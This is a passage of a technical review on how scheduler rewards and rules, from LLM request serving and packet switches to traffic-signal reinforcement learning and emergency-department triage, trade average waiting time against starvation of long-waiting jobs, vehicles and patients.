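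A policy can avoid endless starvation and still leave some jobs waiting for a very long time, and Decima's reward has no term for such waits. Decima's inputs include the tasks remaining in each stage and their average duration, but not how long a job has waited or when its owner needs the result. Mao and colleagues suggest penalising missed deadlines, or basing the reward on the 90th percentile of job durations, the level that only a tenth of jobs exceed. They did show that changing the reward can change the schedule a good deal. When they replaced average completion time with the time at which the last job in a batch finishes, Decima stopped putting small jobs first, and many jobs finished together at the end.

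### Requests to language models

Servers for large language models have brought the problem back. Such a server reads a prompt and then generates the response one token, or word fragment, at a time. It handles many requests together, up to the limits of its memory and processing capacity. One request may need a sentence and the next several thousand tokens of reasoning, and these lengths aren't known when the requests arrive. Designers therefore predict the length of the response, or use the length of the prompt as a rough guide, and serve short requests first. The schedulers described here are hand-written rules, not RL programs, but serving short requests first is meant to achieve the same low average as a count reward.

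To protect long requests, many designers add an ageing rule, which raises a request's priority as it waits. The simplest kind uses a waiting-time threshold. *Clairvoyant* (2026) moves any request to the front of the queue once it has waited more than three times as long as the average short request. *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every request high priority, regardless of size, once it has waited beyond a set threshold. In a crowded system, however, many long requests pass the threshold at once and then block the short ones.

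*Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that limits how often this can happen. It labels each request as short or long and normally admits short ones first. A long request becomes eligible for promotion when its wait exceeds the 80th percentile of past waits. After every five short requests admitted, one promotion becomes due, and it stays due until the scheduler admits the oldest eligible long request.

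They simulated this rule and three others on 100 stretches of real request traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The table gives the waits in seconds. The 99th percentile is the wait that only one request in a hundred exceeds.

| Rule | Average wait | 99th percentile, short requests | 99th percentile, long requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 0.179 | 0.771 | 0.766 |
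| Short first | 0.123 | 0.285 | 2.097 |
| Short first, unlimited ageing | 0.178 | 0.970 | 0.491 |
| Short first, ageing with a quota | 0.146 | 0.565 | 1.446 |

Serving short requests first cut the average wait by 31% but nearly tripled the longest waits among long requests. Unlimited ageing brought those longest waits below their level under first come, first served, but it also lost almost all of the improvement in the average. The quota kept an 18% improvement in the average and removed about half of the increase in the longest waits. At 1.45 seconds, they were still almost twice as long as under first come, first served. The quota is therefore a compromise, and its setting determines which requests wait longer.

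In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic workload, about 15% of requests are long, or one for every 5.7 short ones. A quota of one promotion per five short admissions is barely enough to admit the long requests as they arrive. When they made promotions rarer, the tail got worse again, probably because long requests arrived faster than the quota could admit them.

Wrong predictions can make some long requests wait much longer with little change in the average wait. In the same synthetic workload, with 32 requests arriving per second, Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the long requests as short. Under the plain short-first rule, the average wait rose only from 0.83 to 0.91 seconds. By Little's law, that corresponds to an average queue of about 29 requests instead of 27, so a reward based on queue length would have barely changed. But the 99th percentile wait for long requests rose from 11.1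 to 17.3 seconds, because correctly labelled long requests now also waited behind the mislabelled ones.

### A gentler way to let short requests pass

Instead of a cut-off, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, build ageing into the order of service itself. Their scheduler, UniBoost, starts from each request's arrival time, subtracts a "boost", and serves the request with the lowest result. The boost is

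$$b(w) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{1-e^{-\gamma w}}$$

where $w$ measures the work the server has done on the request so far, counting at least the whole prompt, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rule favours requests with little work behind them. UniBoost adjusts $\gamma$ as traffic changes. It needs no prediction of the response length.

Suppose $w$ is in seconds and $\gamma$ is 0.1 per second. A request that needs one second of work gets a boost of 23.5 seconds, and one that needs 20 seconds gets about 1.5. The shorter request can pass the longer one only if it arrived less than 22 seconds later. SRPT has no such limit, so a new short request can pass a long one that has waited an hour.

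Li and colleagues compared UniBoost with a close relative of SRPT on a mixture of reasoning tasks and ordinary requests, giving the SRPT variant the exact length of every response. UniBoost's 99th-percentile completion time was 35% lower, but its average was 19% higher. SRPT loses some of its theoretical advantage on these servers because interrupting a half-finished response ties up memory or forces the server to repeat work. Still, using exact response lengths did not keep the slowest completion times low, so better prediction alone would not have solved the problem.

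Another test by Li and colleagues supports the view that favoring short requests need not starve long ones. They ran a server group at 99% load with nine short requests for every long one. The 99th percentile for long requests was 197 seconds under the SRPT-like rule and 200 seconds under a standard scheduler that does not rank requests by length. The slowest request took longer under the SRPT-like rule, 246 seconds against 206, but waits for long requests did not keep growing during the test under any scheduler.

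The mix of requests largely explains why this result looks so much milder than the one from the Azure traffic. In this test, a long request involved about 8,000 tokens and a short one about 225, so the short requests made up only a fifth of all tokens and could not delay the long ones much. Zhang and colleagues instead split a continuous range of lengths at a cutoff, which leaves many "short" requests nearly as long as the "long" ones. The earlier calculation for a single server showed the same contrast.

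Designers can thus choose how far to favour short jobs or long-waiting ones. *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) scores each request by its waiting time and its remaining work, and lets the operator set the ratio between the two. Ageing need not reduce performance much, either. In tests on one model of Nvidia chip, *Lightweight Scheduling Policies for Continuously Batched LLM Serving Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that shortest-prompt-first with ageing had the lowest 95th-percentile latency for four of six language models, and the best or equal-best throughput for four.

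Ageing accounts for waiting time, which a queue-length count leaves out, but it does not account for urgency. If a request from someone watching the screen and one from an overnight batch job arrive together and need the same amount of work, they gain priority at the same rate. *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling* leaves this to the operator, who can favour short requests on a server for interactive use and protect long ones where batch work dominates. That works when a server has one kind of user. To tell which of two requests in the same queue is more urgent, the scheduler needs a deadline or a priority label for each.

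## Packet switches: longest queue against oldest packet

When a scheduler ranks jobs by both length and waiting time, it is hard to tell how much each signal contributes. Network switches allow a cleaner comparison because, in the standard model, every packet is the same size and the scheduler follows a fixed rule rather than a learned one. Engineers have studied two such rules that differ only in the number they assign to each queue. One uses the number of packets in the queue, and the other uses how long the packet at the front has waited.

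A switch moves packets from its input lines to its output lines, and in an input-queued switch they wait at the inputs. If each input kept a single queue, a packet bound for a busy output would hold up the packets behind it, even those whose outputs were free. With evenly spread random traffic, this blocking limits a large switch to about 58.6% of its capacity. Designers avoid it by giving each input a separate queue for each output, so a switch with two inputs and two outputs has four queues. Gong, Tune and colleagues write in *Queue-Proportional Sampling* that most switching systems in internet routers and data centres are input-queued.

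At the start of each time slot, at most one packet arrives at each input. The scheduler then picks a matching, which connects each input to at most one output and each output to at most one input. One packet crosses each connection. A two-by-two switch has only two full matchings. The straight one connects input 1 to output 1 and input 2 to output 2, while the crossed one connects input 1 to output 2 and input 2 to output 1. Q₁₂ is the queue of packets at input 1 bound for output 2, and the other queues are named the same way.

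### Sending the most packets now

One possible rule is to choose the matching that sends the most packets in each slot, which leaves as few packets as possible at the end of that slot. *Achieving 100% Throughput in an Input-Queued Switch* (McKeown, Mekkittikul and colleagues, 1999) gives an example where the number of waiting packets grows without limit under this rule.

Their switch has three inputs and three outputs. Input 1 receives packets for outputs 1 and 2, input 2 only for output 1, and input 3 only for output 2. Suppose each of these four streams brings a packet in 47% of slots, so no input or output has a load above 94%. When all four queues hold packets, the switch can send two packets at once in three different ways, one of which leaves out input 1. If the scheduler picks among the three at random, it serves input 1 in at most 92.6% of slots. Packets arrive there in 94% of slots,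 so the backlog at input 1 grows by at least 13 packets every thousand slots.

The rule fails because it ignores which queues are already long. McKeown and colleagues therefore gave each queue a weight and chose the matching with the largest total weight. Under longest queue first (LQF), the weight is the number of packets in the queue. Under oldest cell first (OCF), it is the number of slots the packet at the front has waited. A cell is a fixed-length packet.

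### Why both rules keep the queues bounded

McKeown and colleagues proved that LQF and OCF are both stable for all admissible independent traffic. Traffic is admissible if no input or output receives more than it can handle, and the proof requires every load to be strictly below 1. "Independent" means that arrivals in one slot do not affect arrivals in the next. Stability means that the queues do not grow without bound. In the lecture slides *Switching*, McKeown (2025) treats this as equivalent to 100% throughput.

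The proof for LQF follows the sum of the squared queue lengths, $V = \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2$. A packet that joins a queue of length $L$ raises this sum by $2L + 1$, and a packet that leaves lowers it by $2L - 1$. Over one slot, the expected change is therefore roughly

$$2\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}\,\lambda_{ij} \;-\; 2\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}\,S_{ij}$$

plus a bounded amount, where $\lambda_{ij}$ is the arrival rate at each queue and $S_{ij}$ is 1 if the matching serves that queue and 0 otherwise. The second sum is the total weight of the matching, which LQF makes as large as it can. A theorem of Birkhoff's takes care of the first sum. If no load exceeds 0.9, the arrival rates are no higher than 0.9 times some average of matchings, so the first sum is at most 0.9 times the largest possible weight. The expected change is then at most −0.2 times that weight, plus the bounded amount. Once the queues are long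 enough, $V$ tends to fall.

For OCF, McKeown and colleagues proved in a similar way that the waiting times of the packets at the front of the queues stay bounded. This also bounds the queue lengths, because at most one packet joins a queue per slot, so a queue cannot hold more packets than the number of slots its oldest packet has waited. A bound on queue length does not bound waiting time, however, because a queue can hold a single packet for a million slots.

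### A packet that never leaves

McKeown and colleagues use a two-by-two switch to show that LQF can starve a queue permanently while packets keep arriving at another. For example, suppose Q₁₁ and Q₁₂ hold one packet each and the other two queues are empty. A new packet joins Q₁₁ at the start of every slot, and no other packets arrive. In the first slot, Q₁₁ grows to two packets, so the straight matching has a weight of 2 and the crossed one a weight of 1. The switch serves Q₁₁, which drops back to one packet. Every later slot repeats this, so the packet in Q₁₂ never leaves.

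This does not contradict the stability theorem, because no queue grows. The theorem also does not cover this case, because a packet arriving every slot puts the load on input 1 at exactly 1, just outside the theorem's range. Two packets are left over at the end of every slot, so the switch looks healthy to anyone who monitors only its queue lengths.

If arrivals are slightly rarer, the lone packet does eventually get sent. Suppose a packet joins Q₁₁ with probability 0.99 in each slot. In the first slot without an arrival, the queues tie at one packet each, and McKeown and colleagues let the scheduler settle ties arbitrarily. If it picks Q₁₁, that queue empties, and in the next slot without an arrival only Q₁₂ has a packet to send. The average wait is therefore between 100 and 200 slots, depending on the tie rule. But if Q₁₁ starts with a backlog of 100 packets, it needs about 100 slots without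 an arrival to clear it, and the lone packet waits at least 10,000 slots on average. Under OCF, the lone packet would wait only for the packets that arrived before it, so it would leave by slot 101 at the latest.

The stability theorem implies the same for any switch with admissible independent traffic. The total backlog keeps returning to some moderate level, and each time there is a fixed chance that arrivals pause long enough for the switch to empty. Such a pause eventually happens, so LQF serves every packet, but the theorem doesn't limit how long a packet can wait.

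The independence of arrivals matters here as well as load. Suppose packets reach Q₁₁ in odd slots and Q₂₂ in even slots, one at a time, while a lone packet sits in Q₁₂. Each matching then has a weight of 1 in every slot. A scheduler that always settles ties in favour of the straight matching never serves the lone packet, though no line is more than half busy. The long-run throughput is still 100%, because one stuck packet does not change a long-run rate. Kumar, Pan and Shah (2004), in *Fair Scheduling in Input Queued Switches under Inadmissible Traffic*, note that the guarantee for maximum weight matching covers any admissible traffic that obeys the strong law of large numbers, meaning that its average rates settle over time. This includes regular alternating arrivals.

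### Why age prevents starvation

OCF avoids all this because a packet's weight rises by one in every slot it spends at the front of its queue. In the first example, the packets at the front of Q₁₁ are always fresh, while the packet in Q₁₂ gets older, so the switch serves the Q₁₂ packet in the first or second slot. Afterwards, the total number waiting stays at two, but Q₁₁ has two packets left at the end of each slot instead of one, and every later packet in Q₁₁ waits one slot longer.

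In a larger switch, the scheduler compares whole matchings, so it can pass over an old packet to send younger ones. Sending the old packet displaces at most two others, one from the same input and one bound for the same output. The scheduler can pass it over only if the ages of those two add up to at least its own, so one of them must be at least half as old. For example, a packet that has waited 1,000 slots can be passed over only if a competing packet has waited at least 500. Recent arrivals alone cannot keep it waiting, however many there are, and as long as loads stay below 1, there are eventually no competing packets old enough to delay it.

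McKeown and colleagues aimed for throughput rather than fairness, and they expected designers to add separate mechanisms for sharing capacity between flows. Their algorithms were too complex to put directly into hardware, so practical switches have to approximate them.

### The last packet problem in wireless networks

In a wireless network, nearby links interfere with one another, so the scheduler must choose links that can transmit together. Packets often need several hops to reach their destination. A standard method, back-pressure, gives each link a weight equal to a flow's queue at the sending end minus the same flow's queue at the next hop, then activates the compatible set of links with the largest total weight. Like LQF, back-pressure can handle any load that at least one scheduler could handle. Traffic engineers have adapted back-pressure to road junctions as max-pressure control.

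That guarantee usually assumes that every flow keeps sending packets forever, but real flows end. When a flow ends, no new packets arrive behind its last ones to lengthen the queue, so the weight on their link stays small and the scheduler keeps choosing busier links. Ji, Joo and Shroff (2010) simulated this last packet problem in *Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks*, using a network of seven nodes and six links. Two long flows, from node 1 through 2 to 3 and from node 5 through 6 to 7, received new packets at random in every slot. A short flow from node 2 through 4 to 6 started with ten packets and received no more.

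Ji and colleagues set the long flows to an average of 3 packets per slot, about two-thirds of the maximum of 4.44 that each could have carried, and ran the simulation for a million slots. Under queue-length weights, the delay of the packet at the front of the short flow grew linearly with time, as it would if the packet were never sent. Under their delay-based weights, the delay stayed close to zero. In the two-by-two switch with independent arrivals, permanent starvation required a load of exactly 1, but here the last few packets were still waiting after a million slots even though about a third of the capacity was spare.

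Replacing queue length with the age of the front packet works well when packets make a single hop. With several hops it is harder to prove that the network still carries as much traffic, because packets reach a relay in patterns that depend on the scheduler itself. Ji and colleagues therefore used a difference of ages,

$$\hat{W}_k = W_k - W_{k-1}$$

where $W_k$ is the time since the front packet at hop $k$ entered the network, and $W_0$ is zero. The weight of a link is then $\hat{W}_k - \hat{W}_{k+1}$. Over long periods each queue length is proportional to $\hat{W}_k$, with the flow's arrival rate as the constant, much as in Little's law. Ji and colleagues used this relation to prove that delay-based back-pressure can support the same loads as the queue-length version.

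The two versions behave differently when packets stop arriving. Suppose the front packet at a flow's source entered the network in slot 100, and the front packet at its second hop entered in slot 90. If neither moves, then in slot 1,000 their ages are 900 and 910, so $\hat{W}_1$ is 900, $\hat{W}_2$ is 10, and the first link has a weight of 890. A thousand slots later that weight is 1,890, and it keeps growing until the packets at the source move on. Once the source is empty, $\hat{W}_2$ becomes the full age of the front packet at the second hop, and the second link's weight grows in the same way until the packets there move on.

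### A bursty flow that barely affects the average

Ji and colleagues next simulated a grid of 16 nodes with nine flows. Eight had steady random arrivals. The ninth was bursty, with a batch of packets arriving on average once every hundred slots, and brought in a tenth as many packets as each of the others. For each load level, they averaged ten runs of a million slots.

The average total queue length was similar under both kinds of weight, so by Little's law the average delay across all packets was similar too. But the bursty flow's average, 95th-percentile and 99th-percentile delays were all substantially higher under queue-length weights than under delay-based weights. Under queue-length weights, the probability that one of its packets would exceed a given delay also fell much more slowly as delays got longer.

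Ji and colleagues attributed the similar averages to how little data the bursty flow carried, since it sent only one of every 81 packets. If each of its packets took 100 slots longer to arrive, the average delay over all packets would rise by only 1.2 slots. At the load for which they plotted the tail, this delay would add only two packets to the average number in the network. A count reward would therefore give the two schedulers nearly the same score.

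Queue-length weights can also reduce throughput. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when flows come and go, queue-length scheduling may fail to support loads that a delay-based rule can. They found something similar for a greedy rule that picks links one at a time in order of weight, a faster approximation used because finding the best set of links is generally too slow. In a ring of six nodes with traffic designed to be hard to schedule, the greedy rule with queue-length weights became unstable once the arrival rate rose above 0.33 packets per slot for each flow. With delay-based weights, it remained stable up to about 0.38. Choosing the best set of links reached the limit of 0.5 with either kind of weight.

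### Choosing by queue length and scoring by queue length

LQF uses queue lengths to choose an action, whereas a count reward uses them to score the results. A policy trained on that reward therefore need not favour long queues, and it and LQF can make opposite decisions about the same packet.

In the example with alternating arrivals, LQF may leave the lone packet in Q₁₂ forever, but a policy that maximised the return from a reward based on queue length would send it. Sending it delays one other packet by one slot, after which the switch is empty at the end of every slot, whereas leaving it there loses a point per slot indefinitely. The last packets of the short wireless flow are probably a similar case, because so much capacity was spare. With random traffic, a learned scheduler could still fail to detect such a small gain.

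When packets arrive at Q₁₁ in every slot, the total queue length is the same whether or not the switch sends the lone packet, so a reward based only on that length favors neither choice.

In an overloaded switch, minimising the total number of queued packets can mean starving a queue. McKeown and colleagues describe a two-by-two switch in which Q₁₁, Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ always hold packets and Q₂₂ is empty. Serving Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ together sends two packets per slot, while serving Q₁₁ sends only one, so a policy that minimises the total never serves Q₁₁. Under LQF, by contrast, if each of the three queues gains a packet in every slot, Q₁₁ grows until it is longer than the other two combined, and from then on it gets about a third of the slots.

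LQF needs only a counter for each queue, while OCF needs the arrival time of the packet at the front. So a learning scheduler whose state leaves out waiting times, like those for the road junctions and the heart-scan laboratory, could not reproduce OCF under any reward.

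## Traffic lights: equal averages, unequal waits

Scheduling cars at a road junction is much like scheduling packets in a switch, except that every change of the lights takes several seconds in which hardly anyone moves. A controller that served each car on arrival would therefore waste much of the junction's capacity. A good controller makes some cars wait so that it can change the lights less often. Researchers disagree about how the reward should treat the cars that wait longest.

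### The case for queue length

Zheng and colleagues made the strongest case for rewarding queue length alone. They proved that average travel time depends on the average queue for a fixed group of cars, measured from the first arrival to the last departure. The proof assumes that each car is either standing still or driving at its free speed, which leaves out cars that crawl, but it does not assume steady traffic. Their second claim does require steady traffic. They argue that a controller needs to know only how many cars are in each lane and which movements have a green light, because with constant arrivals these facts determine how the queues develop.

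Zheng and colleagues tested the design in simulated uniform traffic of 550 cars per lane per hour, for which traffic engineers already have a formula for the best signal timing. The queue-length controller nearly matched the formula. They then trained the same controller on other rewards, tuning the weights of each mixture by cross-validation.

| Reward | Average travel time (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
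| Queue length | 31.66 |
| Number of vehicles, moving or not | 33.21 |
| Number of vehicles and queue length | 33.46 |
| Average waiting time and queue length | 34.85 |
| Average waiting time | 37.32 |
| Delay and queue length | 40.02 |
| Delay | 105.57 |

The simple design also trained twice as fast as IntelliLight, an earlier controller with a more complex state and reward. In simulated networks of 4 to 16 junctions with real traffic data, it again had the lowest average travel time. At four junctions in Los Angeles, cars took an average of 127 seconds, compared with 375 under IntelliLight, the next best controller.

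In the uniform traffic, adding waiting time to the queue-length reward raised the average by about three seconds. A city might gladly accept that increase if the change also spared a few drivers a very long wait, but Zheng and colleagues reported only averages, which don't show whether it did.

### How the count can hold back a single car

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) accept that a queue-length reward can minimise total waiting. But they object that it can leave some vehicles with "intolerable long waiting times", because it ignores how long each one has already waited.

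A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a main road brings one car every two seconds, which is 95% of what it can carry, and a single car is waiting on a side road. Letting that car out stops the main road for 10 seconds. With so little spare capacity, the main road takes 200 seconds to recover, and in that time 100 cars lose an average of 5 seconds each. The interruption therefore subtracts 500 points from the reward, while the waiting car subtracts one point per second. If the controller predicts a gap in the main-road traffic within 500 seconds, it earns a higher return by making the car wait for the gap. The time the car has already waited doesn't enter into the calculation, so if no gap has come after seven minutes, the controller may hold the car for another 500 seconds.

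Raeis and Leon-Garcia's remedy is to charge more for each step as a wait gets longer. In the step that brings a car's wait to $d$ steps, the car costs $1 + \alpha(2d-1)$ points, where α (alpha) is a number that the designer chooses. The first step costs 1 + α, the second 1 + 3α and the third 1 + 5α. Since $2d-1$ is the difference between $d^2$ and $(d-1)^2$, each step adds α times the growth in the squared wait. For a car that waits $w$ steps in all, the charges add up to

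$$\sum_{d=1}^{w}\bigl(1+\alpha(2d-1)\bigr) = w + \alpha\,\bigl(1+3+5+\dots+(2w-1)\bigr) = w + \alpha w^2$$

Summed over all cars, the first term is the total waiting time and the second is α times the sum of the squared waits. The total is the same whether two cars wait 10 steps each or one waits 20 and the other doesn't wait. The squares add up to 200 in the first case and 400 in the second, so any α above zero favors the even split.

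Setting α to zero restores the plain count. In the side-road example, with one-second steps and α at 2, the interruption adds a penalty of about 7,200 points, and the waiting car adds the same penalty after about 60 seconds. The controller will therefore hold the car for a gap only if one is expected within a minute, rather than within 500 seconds. Once the car has waited that minute, the limit for any further wait drops to about 25 seconds.

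Small values of α produce most of the effect. At α = 0.01, the first limit has already fallen to about three minutes. If only the squared waits counted, it would be 58 seconds, hardly less than at α = 2.

The design also avoids two problems that the heart-scan laboratory illustrated. First, the penalty builds up while a car waits instead of arriving all at once at the end. Second, the state includes everything needed to compute the reward, namely each approach's queue length and the sum of its cars' waits. The reward equals −(1 − α) times the number of cars waiting, minus 2α times their summed waits. Raeis and Leon-Garcia show how to estimate these sums from queue counts. While a light is red, no cars leave, so the sum grows at each step by the number waiting.

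They trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which the derivation leaves out. Discounted back to the start of a wait, the penalty at each step rises for about the first 100 steps and then falls.

### Two controllers at a simulated crossroads

In Raeis and Leon-Garcia's simulation, a main road with three incoming lanes on each side meets a minor road with two. Main-road cars arrive at random, on average one every five seconds in each direction. Minor-road cars come in bursts, as if released by a traffic light further up the road. Every green lasts at least 7 seconds and follows a 3-second yellow.

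Their controller with α = 2 had much lower 95th-percentile and maximum waits than the one with α = 0. They plotted both measures over training but gave no average waits for the two controllers. The experiment therefore supports the objection to the plain count but doesn't show how much total waiting the remedy adds.

They also compared the α = 2 controller with two hand-written rules. Self-organising traffic lights, which change when queues cross set thresholds, let more main-road cars through without any wait but produced a longer tail of waits, especially on the minor road. Max-pressure, the road version of back-pressure, did as well as the learned controller on the minor road, but the learned controller had the lowest maximum wait on the main road.

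Max-pressure doesn't use waiting times, so its result here is surprisingly good. The bursts may explain it. A platoon that arrives together forms a long queue and soon gets a green light, an advantage that a car arriving alone doesn't have.

*FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) found max-pressure much less fair on a busier layout. The study ran each controller 20 times in a simulation of afternoon traffic at five junctions on an arterial road in Esslingen, Germany. The longest delay averaged 1,247 seconds under max-pressure and 878 under an approximation of SCOOT and SCATS, two adaptive systems that many cities use. The average delay was also higher under max-pressure, at 145 seconds against 127, and drivers from the side roads did worse than those on the arterial.

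Riehl and colleagues then changed the SCOOT and SCATS rule so that accumulated waiting on the opposing roads limits how far a busy phase can extend its green. The average delay fell from 127 to 114 seconds, so accounting for waiting times need not raise the average. The longest delay fell from 878 to 852 seconds, a small change given that individual runs typically differed by around 300 seconds. Median delay fell by 9 seconds on the side roads and by 17 on the arterial, which widened the gap between them, although Riehl and colleagues conclude that the side roads suffered less discrimination.

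### Speed as a reward

In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) compared twelve rewards at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester. They calibrated the traffic with three and a half months of sensor data and gave the controller only data that the real sensors could provide. For each reward, they trained ten controllers, kept the best, and tested it 100 times at each of three levels of demand.

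At the highest demand, slightly more than the junction can carry, a reward for average speed gave an average wait of 15.0 seconds, against 16.2 for queue length. The speed reward was also steadier, with a standard deviation of 3.4 seconds instead of 5.1. A version that scales speed by demand lowered the average further, to 14.3 seconds, but its standard deviation was 5.0, about the same as for queue length. These standard deviations measure how much the average wait varied between simulated runs, not how unequal the waits were among drivers in the same run, so they are not evidence that speed rewards are fairer.

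Cabrejas Egea and colleagues judged the controller by stopped time, but rewarding it for reducing stopped time gave an average wait of 26.3 seconds. They suggest that speeds and queues suit the learning method better because they describe a single moment, whereas stopped time depends on earlier steps. Rewards based on stopped time or queue length also don't penalize the controller when cars crawl through congestion, which may be why rewarding speed worked better at high demand.

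The comparison is not entirely fair to the queue count. The controller can extend a green by 0.6 seconds or begin a change of lights that takes much longer, and the reward uses the queue at the next decision either way, so the counts don't add up to waiting time. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.8, which gives a queue 20 decisions ahead about 1% of its full weight. They compared rewards as designers might use them in practice, but a count taken every second with less discounting might have done better.

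### What designers use now

*The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of obstacles to real-world use, cites a survey of 26 years of research in which 30% of the work based the reward on queue length, 13% on delay and 9% on waiting time. Chen and colleagues knew of no deployed RL signal controller, although Cabrejas Egea and colleagues had written two years earlier that their work was being used to manage real traffic.

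Recent papers still use queue length, often with something added. *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (2025) ignores short queues and weights very long ones more heavily. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) builds a new measure of pressure from queue lengths, still aiming to lower average travel time. Queue length together with waiting time is the second most common reward in the literature that *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviews.

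*A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) uses this combination, adding 0.2 times the cumulative waiting time to the queue so that a few vehicles don't wait indefinitely. If the waiting time is a sum over the cars in a lane, this is Raeis and Leon-Garcia's reward with α at about 0.09, multiplied by a constant. For a network modelled on Monaco, however, the reward is queue length alone. The stated reason is that roads of very different length and capacity make waiting times too variable, which can disrupt coordination among many controllers learning at once. Sun and colleagues gave a similar reason for using a count in the heart-scan laboratory.

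Researchers have also begun to report on the longest waits. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) gives the 99th percentile of waiting times and the longest period for which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds.

### An ambulance is one vehicle

A reward that accounts better for long waits still does little for an ambulance. An ambulance adds one to the queue under a count reward, like any other vehicle. If it has just stopped, it adds the smallest penalty of any vehicle at the junction under the squared-wait reward, and it has to wait a long time before that reward gives it any priority.

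In *SIGMA*, Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They trained a controller for a simulated four-way junction on a reward with separate terms for queues, waiting times, emergency vehicles and smooth signal changes, then retrained it with some of the terms removed. All three versions kept the terms for smooth changes. The table gives waits in seconds, and the longest wait is an average over the four approaches.

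| Other terms in the reward | Average wait | Longest wait | Average emergency wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queues | 70.2 | 177.3 | 71.2 |
| Queues and waiting times | 75.1 | 131.2 | 72.4 |
| Queues, waiting times and emergencies | 77.5 | 133.3 | 23.5 |

With only the queue term, emergency vehicles waited about as long as other vehicles. The waiting-time term cut the longest wait by a quarter but did not shorten the wait for emergency vehicles. The emergency term cut their wait by two-thirds and added 2.4 seconds to the overall average wait.

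An emergency term is not enough if its weight is too small. When Payra and colleagues weighted all the terms equally, emergency vehicles waited 72.5 seconds, no less than without the term. With weights that favoured both emergencies and fairness, the emergency wait fell to 19.9 seconds, the average to 75.9 and the longest to 121.5. All three waits were shorter than in the main version, so some of the extra delay in the table's last row comes from the choice of weights and could be avoided while still giving emergency vehicles priority.

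The controller also needs input on whether an ambulance is coming and which way it will turn. In Payra and colleagues' system, a language model translates a written instruction into a list of movements that need priority. If the language model fails, the list is empty and the ambulance counts as an ordinary vehicle again.

### What priority costs other drivers

Many cities use preemption, in which an approaching emergency vehicle switches the lights to a fixed routine that favours it. Chen and colleagues note that the lights usually take several cycles to return to normal operation. A learned controller can weigh the benefit to the emergency vehicle against this disruption.

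*Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* describes one such system, EMVLight, which controls the signals and also plans the emergency vehicle's route. Junctions get different rewards depending on where the emergency vehicle is. The 2025 paper reports shorter travel times than with existing methods for emergency vehicles and traffic as a whole.

In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, Su, Deng and Sun (2026) let the dispatcher choose how much disruption to accept. Their reward adds points for the emergency vehicle's progress and arrival, and subtracts a small penalty for every queued vehicle. They trained a sequence model on 5,000 simulated episodes, good and bad, to predict which signal settings go with a given return. The dispatcher asks for a high return when the call is urgent and a lower one otherwise. The table shows the results for a grid of 16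 junctions, alongside those of a simple rule that forces a green light at every junction on the route.

| Setting | Emergency travel time (seconds) | Delay per other vehicle (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target return −400 | 138.2 | 5.4 |
| Target return −100 | 108.7 | 8.2 |
| Target return 0 | 88.6 | 11.3 |
| Target return 100 | 72.4 | 16.8 |
| Forced green at every junction | 98.7 | 18.6 |

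Forcing every light was worse than using the learned controller with a target of zero, which was faster for the emergency vehicle and delayed other drivers less. Raising the controller's target from −100 to zero saves the emergency vehicle 20 seconds but delays about 1,950 other vehicles by 3.1 seconds each, or about 100 minutes in total. That is worthwhile only if one second of the emergency vehicle's time counts for at least about 300 seconds of other people's. Raising the target from zero to 100 is worthwhile only if it counts for at least about 600.

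Such ratios may well be justified for a cardiac arrest, where each minute before defibrillation lowers the chance of survival by 7 to 10%, according to studies that Su and colleagues cite. They would be hard to justify for every call, which is a good argument for letting dispatchers change the ratio, whereas a reward based on queue length sets it at one.

The ratios are based on travel times that call for some caution. Su and colleagues say a route of average length takes 120 seconds with no red lights or congestion, yet several of their reported average travel times are shorter than that. The order of the settings is easier to trust than the exact times.

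To account for buses and pedestrians, some designers count people instead of vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe a controller that minimises delay per person, another that rewards trams for keeping to their timetable, and a third that includes the queue of pedestrians in its reward. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* describes a 2025 method that counts delayed travellers in private vehicles, on public transport and on foot. If a bus carries 40 passengers, counting people gives it 40 times the weight of a car with only a driver, and gives a pedestrian the same weight as that driver. But counting people doesn't account for urgency, so an ambulance with two crew members and a patient counts as only three people.

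## Hospital schedulers that put urgency into the reward

Emergency departments routinely grade urgency. At triage, a short first assessment, staff give each patient a level from 1 to 5. On the Australian and Canadian scales, level 1 patients need immediate treatment, and each later level allows a longer wait. A designer can therefore use the level to put urgency into the reward, whereas the heart-scan laboratory's log contained no such number. Several groups have built hospital schedulers around such grades or around limits on waiting, but their RL systems have run only in simulation.

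### Weighting each minute by triage level

Lee and Lee (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department Efficiency by Patient Scheduling Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an emergency department with three doctors, five nurses, an X-ray technician and a CT technician. They took the treatment pathways from records of 11,357 visits to a hospital in Seoul. The records did not cover staffing, so Lee and Lee based the staffing on interviews with an intern who had worked in the department.

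Each simulated patient goes through four to seven steps, starting with triage, registration and evaluation. Whenever a staff member is free, a deep Q-network scores every patient waiting for that kind of staff and picks the one with the highest score. For each patient, it receives the triage level, the weighted wait so far, the next treatment and that treatment's average length. It also receives the share of patients in the queue at each triage level and the share needing each treatment. These shares don't reflect the queue's length, so they are the same for ten patients as for a hundred with the same mix.

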